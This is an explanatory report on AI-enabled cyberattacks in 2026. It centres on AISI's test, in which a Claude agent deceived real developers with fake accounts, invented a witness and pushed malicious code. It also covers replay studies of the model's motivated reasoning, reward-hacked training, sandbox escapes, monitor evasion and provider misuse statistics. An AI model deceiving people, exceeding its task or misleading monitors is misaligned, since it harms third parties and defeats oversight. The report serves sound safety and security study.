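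Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

The agent did more than send phishing messages. It kept up a public argument, answered objections and invented a witness, and for a while it made someone who was right doubt their position. It failed because Demir could check its claims by running the code. People asked to approve a payment or share a document may have no similar way to check.

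The evidence for this case is better than for any of the criminal campaigns. AISI had the agents' complete records and reviewed more than 212,000 messages. Part of the deception took place in public, and one of the people involved has described it to a news agency.

### The alarm and the people who limited the damage

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious contribution. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

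AISI responded within an hour of learning about the unsanctioned actions, but they had begun on 25 July, so the agents had by then been acting on the open internet for up to three days. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents' actions in real time.

Several things outside AISI's control limited the damage. GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, and Demir and the maintainer stopped the main attack. The model also refrained from some more extensive hacking, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. AISI found no real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

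### Why the agent turned on real people

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for a way into the target network, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.

This is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose deception over reporting that it could not finish. A persistent agent could also have kept trying inside the simulated network. Persistence explains why the agent looked for another way to finish, but not why it treated using a stranger's computer as acceptable.

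AISI's second explanation is that the task was hard and, in some runs, misconfigured. In those runs, staff had given agents on the difficult range the instructions for the other range, so the agents wrongly believed that no solution existed within the limits of the task. An agent might then infer that its testers expected it to go beyond those limits. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the information it needed to solve the task as intended, so the wrong instructions can't be the whole cause.

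The third explanation is that AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. It had not thought that models trained to behave well would need such instructions. Later experiments suggest that prohibiting these actions would have made them much less common, but would not have eliminated them.

None of these explanations covers the model's training, which AISI could not examine. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training can strengthen that habit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems.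 Models without this extra training misbehaved less.

The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this sort of behaviour, but it does not show that this happened in Mythos 5. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks that spring and removed those tasks until it had fixed them, though it admits that some flawed tasks got through. It later found no single cause for Mythos 5's faulty reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on.

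### Did the model know that the maintainer was real?

The agent's written reasoning gives mixed evidence about whether it thought the scenario was real. At one stage it concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it kept treating the developers as characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Researchers at the institute then replayed the attack in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Another model simulated the outside world, so nobody was at risk. The researchers stopped the original run just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona" from the agent's summary of its work so far. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer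 was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall, and the model continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers paused the task and asked it directly, it needed about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

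The facts about the maintainer changed what the model said when asked, but only an instruction clearly changed how often it continued the attack. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is far below the rate without the instruction.

The replays have two limits. They began after the agent had planned the attack and was about to carry it out, so they measure only whether it would stop. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, even if no malicious code reached the maintainer.

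Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. The most common, which they list at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. The model interpreted this as bait for an AI agent, but many real programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Several were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must have a solution, so this maintainer must be part of it.

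An observation supports "fictional" over "real" only if it is more likely when the maintainer is fictional than when the maintainer is real. The likelihood ratio is P(observation | fictional) / P(observation | real), and multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the odds that the maintainer is fictional start at 1 to 9. Four observations with a ratio of 1 provide no evidence either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. If the model mistakenly treats each observation as having a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 16 to 9, and it concludes that the maintainer is probably fictional.

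All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and point out that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. One weakness in this argument is that the maintainer was real, and reviewers may be slower to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion than for a false one.

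Anthropic faced a similar question about three incidents in its own tests. In July it explained them by writing that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated, but by September it regretted relying on what the model said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual results from one of these incidents without the history of the task. Attempts to read the model's internal state gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than its written reasoning implied.

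The evidence does not support the claim that the model thought it was playing a game, but it also doesn't show that the model was sure the maintainer was real. In the replays in which models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people in between 11% and 57% of runs, depending on the model. The model had information that the maintainer was real, but often did not apply it to what it was doing.

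### How newer models behaved

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Each had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main obstacle it cited in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
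|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
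| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored 0% for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly rejected it as impractical. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 could overcome the practical obstacles without being any less restrained. OpenAI's rates did rise across successive models, from 0% to 7% to 32%. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported this increase.

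Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. But AISI argues that evaluators should take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated when they were real.

Newer Claude models may have behaved well in the test only because they suspected that somebody was testing them. They were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate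 test, but AISI's experiments can't separate the two explanations.

The results also depend heavily on the design of the test. In Anthropic's simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% or less. But when AISI placed models in the middle of the original attack, those two and GPT-5.5 frequently continued it, and only Opus 5.5 never did. A model that rarely starts such an attack may still continue one that is already in its notes. Mythos 5 had the worst results in both sets of tests, but neither set gives a rate that applies to ordinary use.

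### Other tests that reached real systems

AISI's disclosure was the third of its kind in three weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed an incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a hacking test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls that incident the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking another company.

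| Test | How agents reached the internet | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used an unknown flaw to escape the sandbox | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Misconfigured environment | Fifteen real systems installed a malicious package |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Misconfigured environment | The agent copied a real company's user data and deleted records |
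| Meta | Testing error | The model exploited a flaw at another company |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | AISI allowed it | The agent tried to deceive developers and infect their software |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test records, where it found three incidents. It later found a fourth. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. It then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database. AISI's agent did more to deceive people, but the package did more damage because no one like Demir examined it before those systems installed it.

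In that test, Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, which was untrue. The model therefore had a better reason to think the internet was simulated than it had at AISI, where access was part of the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident, moderate hints that the internet was real made little difference, but unambiguous evidence made the model stop. AISI's replays were less reassuring, since even explicit statements that the internet was real didn't make it stop.

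Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. In replays where Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal Anthropic research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though in most replays it carried on. AISI's test produced both attempts to hide evidence and cooperation between agents, neither of which Anthropic found in its own incidents.

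A model's faulty reasoning can also mislead monitors that rely on it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. AISI's alert was based on where the data was going and did not rely on the agent's description of what it was doing.

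Anthropic has since asked outside testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor agents continuously. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if the agent finds a connection, whereas the statement becomes one more falsehood for the agent to explain away. This fits AISI's finding that an order restrained Mythos 5 far more than information did.

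### Responsibility without an intention to attack

Unlike a data theft by a criminal using an agent, the attack on the maintainer was not intended by any person. Responsibility for it therefore depends on who could have foreseen it and who could have prevented it.

AISI controlled the network, the instructions and the monitoring. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's agents first went beyond their task, which strengthens the criticism.

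Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but faulted its lack of purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the various incidents had different causes but that all the testers had failed to monitor their agents. Their position seems the most reasonable, because even if some dangerous abilities can only be measured in realistic conditions, testers can still watch what the agent does and stop it.

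Anthropic had trained the model and allowed AISI to run it without the usual filters. It had also described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in documents about earlier models. But its checks before release had not shown that the problem was this severe, and it had no control over AISI's network. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely.

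The maintainer and Demir had not agreed to any of this, and they could not have worked out who was responsible. To them, the attack looked like the work of a dishonest programmer with a helpful friend. They learned otherwise because AISI noticed the attack, kept the records and contacted them. If a company's agent did the same thing unnoticed, its victims could not tell whether it was an accident or a crime, and investigators might look for a criminal who did not exist.

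## What 832 banned accounts and 289 reported attacks show

The attacks described so far were often published because they were unusual. Two larger records give a better idea of how typical they are. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking, and a public ledger lists 289 reported attacks in which people used or probably used AI. Neither is a random sample, but they were selected in different ways, so it helps to compare them.

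### What the banned accounts used Claude for

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the methods from the summary and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains this catalogue so that investigators can describe attacks in the same terms. The catalogue lists techniques under each tactic, or broad goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, writing malware is a sub-technique of "Develop Capabilities", a technique for preparing an attack.

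Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 matches, about 17 per account, and found all 14 tactics in the data. The table shows some of the most common uses of Claude, with lateral movement for comparison.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
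| Interfering with security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to prepare an attack. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, as the Chinese and Russian espionage groups did, so those campaigns were far from typical by this measure.

But the 6.5% covers only accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. Someone who had Claude write malware and then moved through a network by hand would count only as a malware writer. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts before their owners got into a network, which would make the later stages of an attack look rarer.

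Attackers also appear to have shifted toward work inside networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, their use of Claude fell by 8.6% for phishing and by 12% for developing capabilities. It rose by 8.9% for finding valid user accounts in a compromised system and by 6.2% for automated exfiltration.

Anthropic published two reports on this shift on the same day, with different emphases. The shorter one, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), presents the shift as a move from breaking into systems to working inside them. In the full analysis, Guru and colleagues call it "subtle" and say that the most common techniques hardly changed. Neither report makes clear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 20% of accounts had used a technique, a relative rise of 8.9% would bring the share to about 22%, while a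 rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to about 29%.

The fall in phishing doesn't show that criminals sent fewer phishing messages. The Braunschweig experiment produced effective ones with modest open-weight models, so people who only want a convincing email have little need to risk a ban from Anthropic.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts.

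| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's harmful intent was, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

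The average score was 46.8. A high score does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, because scores reflect potential consequences as well as actual ones.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless one half contained very few of the 832 accounts. But a modest rise in scores can move many accounts over the medium-risk threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a rise of about six points in the average would produce this change.

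Several things could have raised the scores. Attackers may have made riskier requests, which is how Anthropic mainly interprets the change. Better detection may have found more of the dangerous accounts, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The models also improved during the year, and because the score includes how much the model could help, the same request could score higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. In that case, the danger would have increased even if attackers were trying to do the same things.

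The selection of accounts probably also favoured agent users, because accounts were chosen for having enough detail, and an agent that runs commands leaves a more detailed record than a person who asks a few questions. Four-fifths of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code. The analysis also covers only one provider, so it excludes anyone who used only ChatGPT, Gemini or an open-weight model.

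The data give little support to Anthropic's claim that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. The share of risky accounts within a selected group rose from 33% to 56%, which could have happened even if the total number of attackers had stayed the same or fallen.

Claude graded each person's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. These grades may be too low for a skilled person who gives short instructions, or too high for a beginner who had the model do the work. When Guru and colleagues removed the grades from the score, the ranking of the most dangerous accounts changed little. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

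Removing the skill grade does not test the rest of the score. Anthropic's automated classifiers also supplied some of the impact points, so an error in what they classify as harmful would remain.

The score also makes some of the findings partly circular. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, nearly ten points above the overall average, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk account. The score gives points for potential damage, and someone moving through a victim's network can do a lot of damage, so the result may reflect how Anthropic defines risk as much as who is dangerous.

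The least skilled attackers used Claude for about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer judge attackers' skill by how many techniques they use. That seems right for techniques that a model carries out. But skilled attackers may also do more of the work themselves, and Anthropic's records would not include those techniques.

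### Who runs the ledger and what it counts

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists attacks since January 2023, using reports from AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. Unlike Anthropic's analysis, it covers many providers. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, built it over a few weeks in autumn 2026 to find out how much attackers use AI.

In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says the site has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong, and invites corrections. The 18 November newsletter reported 286 attacks, while the site listed 289 in data dated 17 November.

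The ledger grades the evidence that attackers used AI:

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, victim, government or main investigator states that attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as usage records or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks model-written | 110 |
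| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

An attack can be graded "confirmed" based only on a provider's account of its own records, even if nobody outside the company has checked that account. The grade covers whether attackers used AI, not how much the AI did, so a claim that the AI acted autonomously can still be doubtful in a confirmed case.

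Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through other incident databases. Even when two publishers report the same attack, they may share evidence, as Microsoft and Anthropic did in the Russian case.

The ledger also covers much more than LLM agents. All five of its entries for 2023 involve imitated voices or faces, such as a fake kidnapping call and a fraudulent video call. These are AI-assisted crimes, but they provide little evidence about agents that can break into networks.

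### More attacks or more reports?

According to the ledger, AI assisted a person in 197 of the attacks, was "semi-autonomous" in 67 and ran on its own in 25. AI did attack work itself only in the last two groups.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

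If attacks continue to be reported at the pace of the first ten and a half months, 2026 will end with about 200 reported attacks, 2.5 times as many as 2025. This count includes only attacks that somebody recognises as involving AI and writes about. If that share rose from 2% to 5% of all attacks, the count would be 2.5 times as high even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Such a rise is plausible because investigators now know what an agent's activity looks like, AI companies publish more about misuse, and journalists are more interested. Miessler also built the ledger in late 2026, when recent reports were easier to find than old ones. But companies often publish an attack months after it happens, as Microsoft did with the Russian group's phishing. This delay biases the ledger in the other direction, and it will probably gain more attacks from autumn 2026 as investigators finish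 their work.

A general increase in reporting can't by itself explain why AI did attack work in a larger share of the cases. If investigators had become equally better at finding every kind of AI-assisted attack, the total would have grown but the share would have stayed about the same. In 2025 there were 13 reported attacks in which AI did attack work for every 67 in which it only assisted a person. In 2026 there were 79 for every 98, about four times the earlier ratio. For reporting to explain the whole increase, attacks in which AI did attack work would have to have become about four times as likely to be reported, relative to those in which it only assisted.

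Part of the increase may reflect changes in which attacks get reported. Using a chatbot to write malware was news in 2024 but is hardly worth a report now, while attacks described as "autonomous" still make headlines. The companies that publish these reports also use that word differently from one another, and the ledger uses their descriptions. Still, changes in reporting seem unlikely to explain all of a fourfold increase. The increase also fits the progress of the models, none of which could finish AISI's simulated network before April 2026.

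AI ran on its own in fewer than one in ten attacks in this record, which favours striking cases. The share among all criminals who use AI is probably lower, because the many who only use a model to write or correct malware seldom get a report of their own.

Miessler's second site, also described in the newsletter, lists 154 open-source agent frameworks for hacking. Of these, 14 have appeared in real attacks and seven in confirmed breaches. According to the site, 26 groups have used those 14.

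### Reports from governments

Governments can provide evidence that does not come from the companies selling the models. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. The agency said in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that every attack it knew of had succeeded. The agents had looked for weaknesses, chosen tools, evaluated the results and planned the next steps. They exploited known flaws and passwords that were easy to guess.

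The success rate fell as more reports came in.

| Date | Attacks reported | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not given | All |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 |
| 7 December | 12 | 3, plus one by paid researchers |

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain the first change. Three of the first five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Small and medium-sized companies were also among the victims.

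Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that six of the ten attacks targeted cantonal authorities, and one of those six succeeded. The attackers also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed at two financial companies.

The total number of successes should not have fallen from four to three, so the counts probably cover different things. Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) describes the twelve December reports as attacks on critical infrastructure, which would leave out the smaller companies in the first count. At least one was not a crime, because security researchers had attacked a target in the postal sector as part of a programme that pays people to find flaws.

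The falling success rate shows how early reports can mislead. The first announcement alone would have led readers to conclude that agents always succeed. An organisation that loses data has a strong reason to investigate and tell the authorities, while one that repels an attack may never notice that an agent was involved. After a public warning, more organisations check their records and report failed attempts.

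The University of Lugano itself disclosed one of the successful attacks. In mid-November, attackers took data on about 8,000 users through a flaw in software for creating forms. The university's operating director, Alan Valnegri, said the attack appeared from the records to be automated because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. An ordinary script could also have done that. The Swiss agency may have better evidence for the cases it confirmed, but it did not explain in its announcement how it established that attackers had used agents.

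According to The Hacker News, Italy's national incident-response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, includes a breach that an unnamed organisation reported to Spain's data protection authority in September 2026. Someone had reportedly used an agent to change personal data and read invoices. The authority was still reviewing the case and had not identified the attacker or the model.

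These reports make it much harder to dismiss attacks that use LLM agents as marketing by AI companies. They are less useful for measuring growth in such attacks, because agencies that warn about a threat also receive more reports of it.

General figures on cyberattacks don't show whether AI is causing more of them either. Netzwoche's *Cyberbedrohungen setzen die Schweiz weiter unter Druck* (2026) reports that the number of incidents reported to the Swiss agency stayed stable in the first half of 2026. If AI was already causing many extra attacks, they did not show up in that total. Attackers may instead have been using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. In October, the agency received 1,587 voluntary reports in one week, the most since at least early 2025, according to Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026). These reports covered incidents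 of every kind, with or without AI.

Florian Schütz, who directs the Swiss agency, says attacks are becoming faster and more intense, though he does not expect an "apocalypse". The agency advises organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Many will find that difficult, since installing them typically takes about a month.

### The attack on Perplexity

Failed attacks rarely become public, but the AI company Perplexity described one in detail. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), an agent tried for about two weeks in October and November 2026 to get into the company's systems. It was looking for login details that would let its operator use two of the newest AI models through Amazon's cloud service at someone else's expense.

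The agent did not reach Perplexity's internal services, private customer data or secrets. It was easy to notice because at one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's own agent product flagged the activity on 2 November.

The best evidence that an agent carried out the attack is an exposed server where investigators found more than 10,000 files from the operation, including the agent's workspaces. The agent used an open-source framework, tried other methods when one failed, and operated almost entirely on its own.

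The server also showed that the same operation had targeted two other companies. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operation stole secrets from both. If Perplexity had published only what happened on its own systems, the operation would have looked like a clear failure, even though it succeeded against two of its three known targets.

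Perplexity has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the agent product that flagged the attack. But it identified itself and described what the attacker tried, so outsiders know which company to ask about it.

### Blocking harmful requests without blocking defenders

Anthropic used the analysis of banned accounts to change its safeguards. Guru and colleagues write that the company expanded its use of classifiers and probes, which detect signs of misuse inside the model as it works. These now cover more of the techniques associated with high risk scores.

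Anthropic is also developing signals for behaviour that has no entry in MITRE ATT&CK, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself or deciding where in a network to go next. It is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could include such behaviour.

Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Unlike a ban, a block can stop the model from helping before the damage is done. But a filter that checks each request separately can miss an attacker combining ordinary techniques, or can block one step without stopping the attack, as in the New York ransomware experiment. Monitoring the whole task is therefore more promising, though it can detect an attack only after several steps.

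Real-time blocking also affects people who defend networks, because a penetration tester may ask for the same code as a criminal. The Swiss agency recommends regular penetration tests and points out that specialists and attackers use the same agents. An overly strict filter could also have blocked Sinan Can Demir from getting help to examine the malicious code from AISI's test.

Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model receives 100,000 requests about security, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate. This is why a provider can't simply tighten the filter until no attacker gets through.

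Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using its models for work that could also serve an attacker. This reduces the number of wrongly blocked requests, but someone has to establish who the defenders are. A large security company can prove its role more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. Verification also can't guarantee that the person using an approved account is the one Anthropic approved.

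Very little is known about how well these measures work. Guru and colleagues give no figures for how many harmful requests the filters stop, how many legitimate ones they block, or how many banned users return. A fall in misuse on Claude alone would not show success, because attackers could have moved to another model.

At least one hacker seems to have turned to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek after Western AI services refused the hacker's requests, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor. The model's autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past the targets' login checks, but the hacker stole data in other attacks carried out by hand.
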